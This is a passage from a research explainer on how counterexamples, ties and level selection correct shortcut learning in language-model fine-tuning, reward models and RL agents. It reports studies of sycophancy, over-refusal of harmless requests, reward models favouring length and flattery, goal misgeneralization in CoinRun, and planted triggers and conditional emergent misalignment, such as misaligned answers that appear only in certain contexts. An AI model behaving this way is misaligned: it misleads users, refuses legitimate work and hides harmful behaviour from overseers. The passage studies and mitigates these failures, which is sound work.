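The researchers generated 100,000 of these prompts and then tested each model on the claims without the user's opinion. They removed any claim a model got wrong from that model's training set. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it can't learn what the correct answer depends on, and the labels are effectively random. The filter was necessary. A 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, a Google model, became almost perfect on a later test when trained on filtered data, but behaved erratically when trained on unfiltered data.

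The models were trained for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts remaining prompts to one part ordinary instruction data. They then matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer. The training prompts had contained only claims with a definite answer, so the correction carried over to a different kind of question.

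The effect was much larger for absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected these almost every time if the user gave no opinion, but tended to agree if the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed them. After the training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them either way. Making the new prompts 16% of the training mixture was enough for this test. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after the training. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had only been guessing whether the claims were true, in which case the filter kept claims that it had judged correctly by chance.

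Every sum in the test was false, so "disagree" was always correct. The test can't show whether the models would still agree with a user who was right. The researchers considered adding true sums, but found in early trials that the models couldn't reliably recognise them as true even when the user gave no opinion.

The method still works on newer small models if they know the answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to SmolLM, an open-weight model, training on each true-or-false item both with and without the added context. Sycophancy fell from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 test items. Before training, the model already answered 97% of the items correctly in one of the two conditions, so it probably didn't have the 8-billion-parameter model's problem.

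*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes taking the target answers from the model itself. The researchers recorded the model's answer to a question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user said they preferred a particular wrong option. This keeps the training answers at the model's current standard, whereas answers from an older model can make the newer model worse. But the user's suggestion in these pairs is always wrong, so the model could instead learn never to choose what the user suggests. Counting how often it picks a wrong suggestion wouldn't reveal this.

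### When the user is right

Outside these datasets, a user's opinion usually carries some information. Suppose a user is right about 80% of yes-or-no claims, and a model is 60% confident that a claim is true. If the user says it is false, the model's confidence should fall to 27%:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27.

The model's log-odds for its initial answer are +0.4 nats, and the user's opinion should shift them by −1.4, to −1.0, so the model should change its answer. In Wei and colleagues' data, the same opinion should shift the log-odds by zero. A model that fully learns to give the user's opinion no weight will ignore a well-informed user.

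*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this side effect by having a hesitant user suggest the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had got wrong. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. Because the user was always right, a model that agreed with everyone would have scored 100%, so these figures can only be interpreted alongside a test in which the user is wrong.

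Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with supporting evidence. A good assistant should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Before extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to 70.5% of the unsupported challenges and corrected itself after 60.7% of the notes.

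The researchers then trained four open-weight models to keep their correct answers when challenged. These examples contain a follow-up message without evidence, and the right response is always to stand firm. "Never change your answer" fits them perfectly. In a second version, they added the missing cell, examples in which the follow-up contained evidence and the model changed its answer. The table shows three of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with changes in percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning:

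| Model and dataset | Giving in, trained only to stand firm | Correcting itself, trained only to stand firm | Giving in, trained on both | Correcting itself, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, common misconceptions | −34.4 | −1.7 | −33.4 | +9.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, obscure facts | −19.4 | +0.1 | −19.8 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fact-checking | −17.6 | −30.4 | −10.2 | −14.5 |

On common misconceptions, adding the missing cell made the model better at using evidence, and it still resisted unsupported challenges. Adding the cell also helped on fact-checking, but the smaller Llama still ignored more notes than it had before. The worst result came from preference training, where Llama-3.1 gave in 32.9 points less often on fact-checking but corrected itself 53.7 points less often.

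Ma and colleagues report that training only to stand firm reduced giving in for 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but nine of those 13 involved a trade-off. With both kinds of example, six of the 16 combinations involved a trade-off. These counts make the problem look more uniform than it is, because any loss counts as a trade-off, however small. In the first row of the table, training only to stand firm counts as a trade-off because of a 1.7-point drop, which is about one question on that test.

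The researchers' explanation is that the model uses much of the same internal machinery to give in as it does to correct itself. The internal directions associated with the two behaviours had an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84. But the researchers measured each direction by comparing a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so some of the similarity may just reflect the presence of another message. Comparing a follow-up that contains evidence with one that doesn't would be more informative.

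The same pattern appears across models that had not been trained for the purpose. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when a user endorsed it and when a source described as reliable did. Models that adopted the user's position less often also tended to adopt the reliable source's position less often. A low sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model resists changing its position even when it should, so a developer needs examples of justified changes in both the training data and the test.

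### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Safety training can cause a similar problem called over-refusal. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and a model trained to refuse them may learn to refuse that wording too. It then turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The intended concept is harmful intent and the shortcut is the wording, so the obvious counterexample is a harmless request that uses the same words, paired with a helpful answer.

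Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made such counterexamples by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one for help accessing the cabinet and retrieving the documents "legally and securely". This gave them 248 harmless requests closely matched to the harmful ones.

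They then trained models whose original safety training had been stripped out. One version learned from harmful requests with refusals plus about 22,000 general tasks, and another from the same harmful requests plus the 248 matched ones. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general tasks | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests chosen to sound harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
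| Refuses ordinary requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched requests did far more to prevent needless refusals than almost 90 times as many general tasks, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that sound harmful. It also complied with more harmful requests on SorryBench, where the number rose from about 6 to about 35 out of roughly 440. The same happened with Qwen2.5, which refused 51.55% of OR-Bench-Hard requests instead of 99.55% and complied with 4.85% of harmful requests instead of 0.45%.

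Much of the effect comes from how closely the counterexamples resemble the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.11% to between 54% and 61%, while compliance on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to between 3% and 5%. Close counterexamples set the boundary between refusing and helping where harmful and ordinary requests are most alike, and where the model is most likely to make mistakes in either direction.

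The size of the benefit is less certain. The comparison model refused 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 general tasks, which is strange, so the comparison run may have been badly balanced. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless or evasive answer to a harmful request counts as compliance. The rewriting may also have created a new shortcut. If many of the harmless versions contain an assurance such as "legally", a model can learn to help whenever one appears, and anyone could then add the word to a harmful request.

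Remedies for over-refusal often seem to increase harmful compliance somewhat, even when they involve no retraining. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested methods such as rephrasing the prompt and steering the model's attention away from alarming words. On four Llama models, every method increased compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts, although the newest model balanced the two better.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found almost no loss of safety. They had one language model write harmless requests that sounded as dangerous as possible while another checked that they were harmless. They kept only requests that at least one model in a test pool refused. They added 1,300 of these, with answers, to 12,000 examples from Tülu 3's data and trained five pretrained models on the mix. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of acceptable answers rose from 57.37% to 98.82%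 on new requests from the same pipeline and from 44.58% to 64.67% on OR-Bench-Hard. Its safety score on SorryBench rose from 94.67% to 95.56%, and the other models' safety scores mostly stayed level or improved slightly.

Zhang and colleagues' scoring probably explains part of the difference between their results and those of Xue and colleagues. They count a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful requests. Their training answers all take this form, distinguishing the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, helping with the safe reading and warning about the other. A model that answered every request this way could score well on both tests without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

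But the explanations in the answers may also help the model learn the distinction. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusals in safety data into the statement of refusal and the reason for it, and found that the statement contributed to needless refusals. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests, with rare lapses in safety. A reason has to mention what is harmful about the specific request, so it gives the model less opportunity to rely on the request's wording alone than a stock refusal, which can follow any request that sounds dangerous.

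## Does the method work when a model is trained by preferences or reward?

After supervised fine-tuning, most chat assistants go through further training without answers to copy. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the assistant learns to favour the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical reward for the result.

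In preference data, the confounded features are differences between two answers, and the intended concept is which answer is better. If the better answer is also always longer, or always more flattering, the comparisons can't show which property made it win.

Many developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that the first answer wins, so a lead of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. The loss is −ln *p*, as for a classifier, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer that actually won. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly, and an answer's score is

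β ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model),

where β is a constant.

A counterexample is then a pair in which the better answer is the shorter one. Its two answers fill both conflict cells, better but not longer and longer but not better. But such pairs only teach the reward model that quality should outweigh length. A reward model that adds 3 nats for the better answer and 1 nat for the longer one ranks every such pair correctly, yet still scores the longer of two equally good answers higher. An assistant trained to maximize that score can then raise it by padding everything it writes.

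In reinforcement learning, the shortcut can be any cue that always accompanies the reward, such as the goal's location. The model's behaviour also affects its training data, because it learns only from the actions it tries.

### Do preferences change which feature a model learns?

The 2026 study that ranked text features by strength found little difference between preference training and supervised fine-tuning. Trained behaviours followed the classifier's feature about 90% of the time under both methods. On a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always), supervised fine-tuning scored 0.81 and DPO 0.80. When the researcher ran a pair of features with both methods, the same feature won under each.

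Refusals followed the classifier's feature about as reliably (0.83), but expressions of caution (0.60) and disclosures (0.56) did so less often. The researcher also trained a reward model on preferences in which quality was correlated with style, and the model learned the same style features that had prevailed when used as labels. The behaviour comparisons covered only pairs with a clear difference in strength, so results could differ for closely matched pairs. The study did not test reinforcement learning.

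Training methods seem to differ more when the confound is partial. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on maths problems, instructions with constraints, and questions about a document. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The researchers built artificial training data for each task and set the degree of spurious correlation to 10% or 90%. Some versions of the data contained an ambiguous cue, and others covered too narrow a range of cases.

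Across 162 checkpoints, models often, but not always, did worse at 90% than at 10%. DPO and KTO were more robust than supervised fine-tuning in maths. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most document questions, though its accuracy collapsed in one condition, "omission".

These results are compatible with the feature-strength study, where the confound was perfect. When the confound is partial, accuracy also depends on how well each method uses the informative examples and teaches the task. A developer who switches from supervised fine-tuning to DPO therefore still needs to test for the shortcut.

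### Counterexample pairs for reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counterexample pairs can correct existing reward models. It studied four open models, all trained on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs, and five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

They first measured how much the models favoured each feature. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a test pair had therefore been rewritten, so traces of editing couldn't distinguish them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

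The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The confound in the original training data was weak, since in a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. A reward model can apparently develop a strong preference for a feature that barely predicts the label, much as Hermann and colleagues' networks relied too heavily on features that were easy to extract.

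To make counterexamples, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. In the jargon pairs, for example, a plain answer now beat a worse one full of jargon. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary pairs to keep the data closer to normal use. The table shows the results averaged over the four models. Disagreement is the share of test pairs on which the model and the human majority chose different answers.

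| Feature | Counterexample pairs | Change in how often models prefer the answer with the feature (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

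Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models' preference moved much closer to the human rate, but the models disagreed with people about as often as before. If every changed verdict went from the longer answer to the shorter one, about 9 verdicts in 100 became right and 6 became wrong. The models had learned to choose long answers less often, but had not learned very well when a long answer is justified.

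Disagreement rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. The counterexamples always put the feature in the worse answer, so a model could fit them perfectly by preferring whichever answer had less of it. Comparing the models' preferences with people's before writing counterexamples would have shown that these two features didn't need them.

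The training reduced general accuracy only slightly, as measured by RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Scores stayed essentially the same after training on one feature at a time. Training on a combined set of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the average score by about 0.9%. The combined training also reduced the preference for longer answers to 45.2%, for jargon to about 23% and for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5%. However, RewardBench is a coarse measure and could miss a loss of accuracy on questions where a long or technical answer is best.

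When a language model rewrites an answer, it can also change the answer's quality by accident. *DynaCF* (2026) instead builds its counterfactual answers with simple rules that alter surface cues but keep the main content of the preferred answer. Such rules work better for formatting than for vagueness, which a program can't easily add or remove.

### Ties

Preference data allow another kind of corrective example, with no direct equivalent in the 2×2 grid. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, train on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the shortcut. They pick the winner of each tie at random. If a model gives the longer answer log-odds of *m*, its average loss on such a pair is

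−½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*), where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)).

The loss on ties is lowest at *m* = 0, where the model has no preference, so ties push the model towards ignoring length. Counterexample pairs can overshoot and make it prefer shorter responses.

Moya and colleagues also explain why balancing the data may not be enough. They analyse a simplified version of DPO in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The shortcut can gain weight because winners have more of it on average. It can also gain weight when winners and losers have equal amounts on average, if the difference in the shortcut between the winner and loser of each pair is correlated with their difference in quality.

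Suppose that in half the pairs the winner is better by two units and longer by one, while in the other half it is better by one unit and shorter by one. The longer answer wins exactly half the time. But weights of 2/3 on quality and −1/3 on length give every pair the same margin:

- large quality gap: 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1
- small quality gap: 1 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

These are the smallest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1, the same criterion as in the earlier toy model. The trained model would prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, although length didn't predict the winner. More data of the same kind would not change this.

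*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method. The method adds pairs that all favour one direction, in an amount meant to cancel the average difference in style, but this leaves the correlation between style and factual accuracy in place. Adding tied pairs with randomly chosen winners weakens the effect of both the average difference and the correlation.

Under simplifying assumptions, the effect of ties depends on their proportion. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, the shortcut's weight shrinks to at most

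α / (α + (1 − α)*k*)

of its former size, where *k* is how much the shortcut varies in the ties relative to the ordinary pairs. With 25% ties and *k* = 1, the shortcut keeps up to 75% of its weight. With *k* = 5, it keeps up to 37.5%, so ties with a large difference in the shortcut do more.

The proportion of ties to ordinary pairs matters here for much the same reason as with Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct". No general rule can fit labels chosen at random, so ties and ordinary pairs have conflicting effects on the model throughout training.

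In a test with a language model, the researchers generated pairs of hotels whose quality depended on price, distance and rating. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size also correlated with quality.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details track quality, as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Correlation suppressed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
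| Correlation reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Training on ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing performance on ordinary data. The tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it suppressed, which is odd because it still relied a little on the details. The test sets may have differed in difficulty.

The choice of ties also matters, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores the two answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) score a pool of candidate ties with a model trained on the ordinary pairs and keep those whose two scores differ most. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in testing,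 accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selecting ties this way requires only a forward pass for each candidate, but developers still have to work out how to make reliable ties and how many to use.

Someone still has to judge that two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the original ties paper, a reader describes a developer who can't observe true quality but can get a careful judgement of it. The authors agree that ties could then make the model rely less on features that fool a hasty judge, but couldn't make it more accurate than the careful judgement. If careful judges also fall for flattery, they may label a flattering answer and a better plain one as a tie.

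### How much contrary evidence reinforcement learning needs

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' design with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended concept and for negative text otherwise.

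In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The concept was a rating above 6, and the shortcut was the word "review" placed before the rating. The researchers varied the share of shortcut-only prompts, in which the word appeared with a low rating. As in Lovering and colleagues' English experiments, no training prompt had the concept without the shortcut.

With no counterexamples, models earned more reward on conflict prompts when the concept was easy to extract relative to the shortcut. The easiest concepts needed no counterexamples. For harder ones, the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on shortcut-only prompts was 1% in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

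The 50% figure probably doesn't represent a successful correction. At that rate, half the prompts have only the shortcut, a quarter have both features and a quarter have neither, so negative text is right for 75% of them. On the space-counting task, reward fell sharply on prompts with both features when the counterexample rate was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which is right for every shortcut-only prompt but doesn't require learning the concept.

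The correction also worked less reliably on concept-only prompts. More counterexamples helped with these prompts in the rating task, and the easiest concept worked from the start, but results in the other tasks were mixed. The researchers also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results may overstate how reliable the training was.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and these experiments leave out one difficulty of reinforcement learning. A counterexample has the greatest effect in supervised fine-tuning when the model is confidently wrong, but in reinforcement learning such a model rarely tries the right response, so it rarely earns reward for it. If a model gives the right response to a counterexample 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Otherwise all eight attempts earn the same low reward,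 and the model learns nothing from a method that compares them with each other.

A strong shortcut makes the model much less likely to produce the right response. A model that favours the wrong response by 10 nats produces the right one about once in 22,000 attempts. Counterexamples in the training data may then have no effect until the developer demonstrates the right response with some supervised fine-tuning. GPT-2 probably produced both positive and negative text often enough in its task to avoid this problem.

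### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of a confounded reward comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it. The character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else is rewarded. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

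When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

They then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end. Moving it more often reduced these failures further.

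The raw success rate understates the original failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin. But a baseline that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in about 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

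Those accidental successes may help explain why so few moved coins were enough. An agent running to the right would often hit a coin and earn the reward early, so it could learn that the coin mattered. If the moved coins had been in places the agent never visited, 2% might have had no effect.

In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, starting with the cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarging the region where it could appear. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

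In a second maze, colour and shape were confounded. The goal in training was always a yellow line, and in the test the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to favour colour over shape. Agents, like classifiers, can clearly prefer one feature over another when the reward doesn't separate them.

### Finding the rare levels automatically

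*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples can fail in reinforcement learning. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the shortcut conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the shortcut then has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce that agent.

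Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. The regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent earns. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. An automatic level designer that searches for high regret keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Nobody has to identify the shortcut first. They prove that an agent trained to near-optimal worst-case regret will also do nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels from the same set.

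In grid mazes, training on randomly drawn levels failed when 1% of them separated the goal from the shortcut, while training on levels selected by regret still taught the intended goal. The selection methods did not always find the ideal agent, and the more advanced ones did better. Regret-based selection raises the effective counterexample rate, as repeating rare examples does in supervised training, but it also adjusts that rate to the agent's current mistakes.

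The method requires conflict levels that already exist or that a program can generate, and a reward that is correct in those levels. A maze program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. But a reward model that scores an assistant's answers may favour length or flattery, and the search for high regret would then select the prompts on which the assistant isn't flattering enough.

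## When do counterexamples backfire?

Counterexamples eliminate the rules they contradict, but a model can switch to another wrong rule that still fits the training data. It may keep the shortcut and learn exceptions to it, pick up a different shortcut, or predict the opposite of what the original shortcut would. Any of these can raise accuracy on new counterexamples that resemble the ones in training.

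### Keeping the shortcut but adding an exception

Suppose the team with Spanish code and English prose asks a language model to write its counterexamples, and the language model puts a title at the top of each one. Nothing else in the training set has a title.

| Passage | Title | In training | "Code" rule | "Language, reversed if there is a title" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | No | Yes | code | code |
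| English prose | No | Yes | prose | prose |
| English code | Yes | Yes | code | code |
| Spanish prose | Yes | Yes | prose | prose |
| English code | No | No | code | prose |

Both rules fit all the training data. The second fails on ordinary English programs, which don't have titles.

The title is harder to detect than the licence header in the toy model, which appeared only on code and so would have shown up in a count against the label. Half of the titled passages are code and half are prose, so a title alone doesn't predict the label. The team would have to count titles and language together, or train a classifier to tell the counterexamples from the rest of the data.

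The rule is also harder to learn than a plain shortcut, because the title has to reverse the effect of language. A classifier that only adds up separate evidence from the title and the language can't express it, though a fine-tuned network can. A model that detects code easily will probably learn the code rule instead. The risk of learning the title-and-language rule is greater for concepts that models detect poorly, such as lying.

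A model can learn a shortcut from a mark as small as one token. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single date into every training text of one class. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they put a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 98.7% to the class that had carried dates in training. When the dates had been in the other class's training texts instead, 98.0% went to that class. A model trained without dates split the texts 56% to 44%.

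Mateos Salles and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one version of the experiment, they inserted more tokens into half the texts of one class and compared accuracy with and without them. The tokens raised accuracy by 12.3 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but by less than one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The Llama may have relied on the tokens less, or it may have already been so accurate that they couldn't help much. In all these experiments the mark predicted the label directly, so the results show that a model can detect a tiny mark, but not that it will learn an exception based on one.

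### When clean data creates a trigger

Contrasting examples can teach a conditional rule to a model that had learned almost nothing from the original data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started with "poisoned" examples that all carried a mark, then added clean examples of the same task without the mark.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists had no German in them, but a model can pass on a habit to a copy of itself through unrelated outputs. A copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, the resulting model answered 72% of conversational questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

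| Marked training examples | Behaviour measured when the mark is present | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game the stated grading criterion | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
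| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reads patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image network. In the third row, the mark is an instruction that only passing the grading script matters, and the figures come from the worst point in each training run. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under that instruction, so the effect in this row is much smaller than in the others.

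Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model first associates German with the number task, because the task and the name always occur together. Clean lists show the task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Counterexamples are supposed to separate features this way, but here they leave a feature that nobody wanted the model to use.

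Earlier experiments on refusals found that counterexamples work best when they closely resemble the examples they correct. But close resemblance also led to more misaligned answers here. When a fifth of the data consisted of answers that gamed their grading criterion, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time if these were mixed with clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with maths problems. If a developer writes closely matched counterexamples but leaves a mark that distinguishes them, the model has little other than that mark to link to the difference in behaviour.

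The researchers planted the poison and the marks, and the language models were small. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trigger from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Their explanation doesn't account for this result.

### Misbehaviour confined to certain contexts

Benign data can also hide a problem that would otherwise be obvious. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. A common remedy is to mix in benign examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this remedy removes the misbehaviour or only restricts it to contexts that resemble the bad examples.

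Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish, so the data fit the rule "be harmful when the subject is fish". The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry".

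In a second experiment, the fine-tuning data combined insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The benign chat differed from the code in both subject and format, so the model could fit both sets by behaving differently on each.

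Benign data still helped. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful chats, instead of mixing the two, reduced the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues recommend such methods as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard questions as proof that the behaviour is gone.

A model can learn conditional rules from ordinary training data that contains no harmful examples. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* reports that Tülu 3 learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian.

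### Swapping one shortcut for another

A few counterexamples may only move a model's errors from one group of examples to another. Suppose a classifier gives the label "code" to 5% of English programs and 5% of English prose. After the team adds some English programs to the training set, the classifier gives that label to 40% of both, so it still can't tell them apart. Its accuracy on English programs has risen from 5% to 40%, but its accuracy on English prose has fallen from 95% to 60%.

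Jha and colleagues used this kind of comparison to detect the swap in their number sequences, where the networks seemed to start treating the absence of a 2 as evidence for a positive label instead of a negative one. They compared how often the networks labeled concept-only sequences positive with how often they did so for sequences with neither feature. The gap stayed flat at first and widened only with more counterexamples, when the networks began to use the concept.

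A complete swap would fit the data badly, though, because only 2% of the sequences without a 2 were positive (2,000 concept-only sequences, compared with 100,000 that had neither feature). The networks may have changed only partway, or used other patterns as well.

Whether more counterexamples led the networks to learn the intended concept depended on how easy the concept was to detect and on which conflict cells the counterexamples came from. When the concept was the presence of a 1, the networks learned it easily. When it was two equal neighbouring numbers, they stopped relying on the shortcut, the presence of a 2, once there were as many shortcut-only sequences as sequences with both features, but they still made little use of the concept. The researchers suspect that such networks use patterns such as particular pairs of numbers from the training set, which would be useless in testing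 because the test sequences used different numbers.

For this hard concept, when the training set had at most ten counterexamples of one kind, no amount of the other kind improved accuracy on the scarce kind. When concept-only examples made up about 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only examples sometimes made results worse. Across 1,191 trained networks and all four concepts, shortcut-only counterexamples improved accuracy on shortcut-only sequences but had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy on concept-only sequences.

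Jha and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, but pretrained models can also learn new shortcuts from counterexamples, as BERT did with passive sentences. The hand-edited examples that Joshi and He studied strengthened a shortcut based on negation.

### Reversing the shortcut

If counterexamples outnumber agreeing examples, the shortcut predicts the opposite label. Suppose the team starts with 1,000 Spanish programs and 1,000 English prose passages, then adds equal numbers of English programs and Spanish prose passages. The last column shows how much Spanish text should shift a model's log-odds towards "code".

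| Counterexamples of each kind | Spanish code | Spanish prose | Share of Spanish passages that are code | Evidence for "code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | +2.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% | −1.1 nats |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | −2.2 nats |

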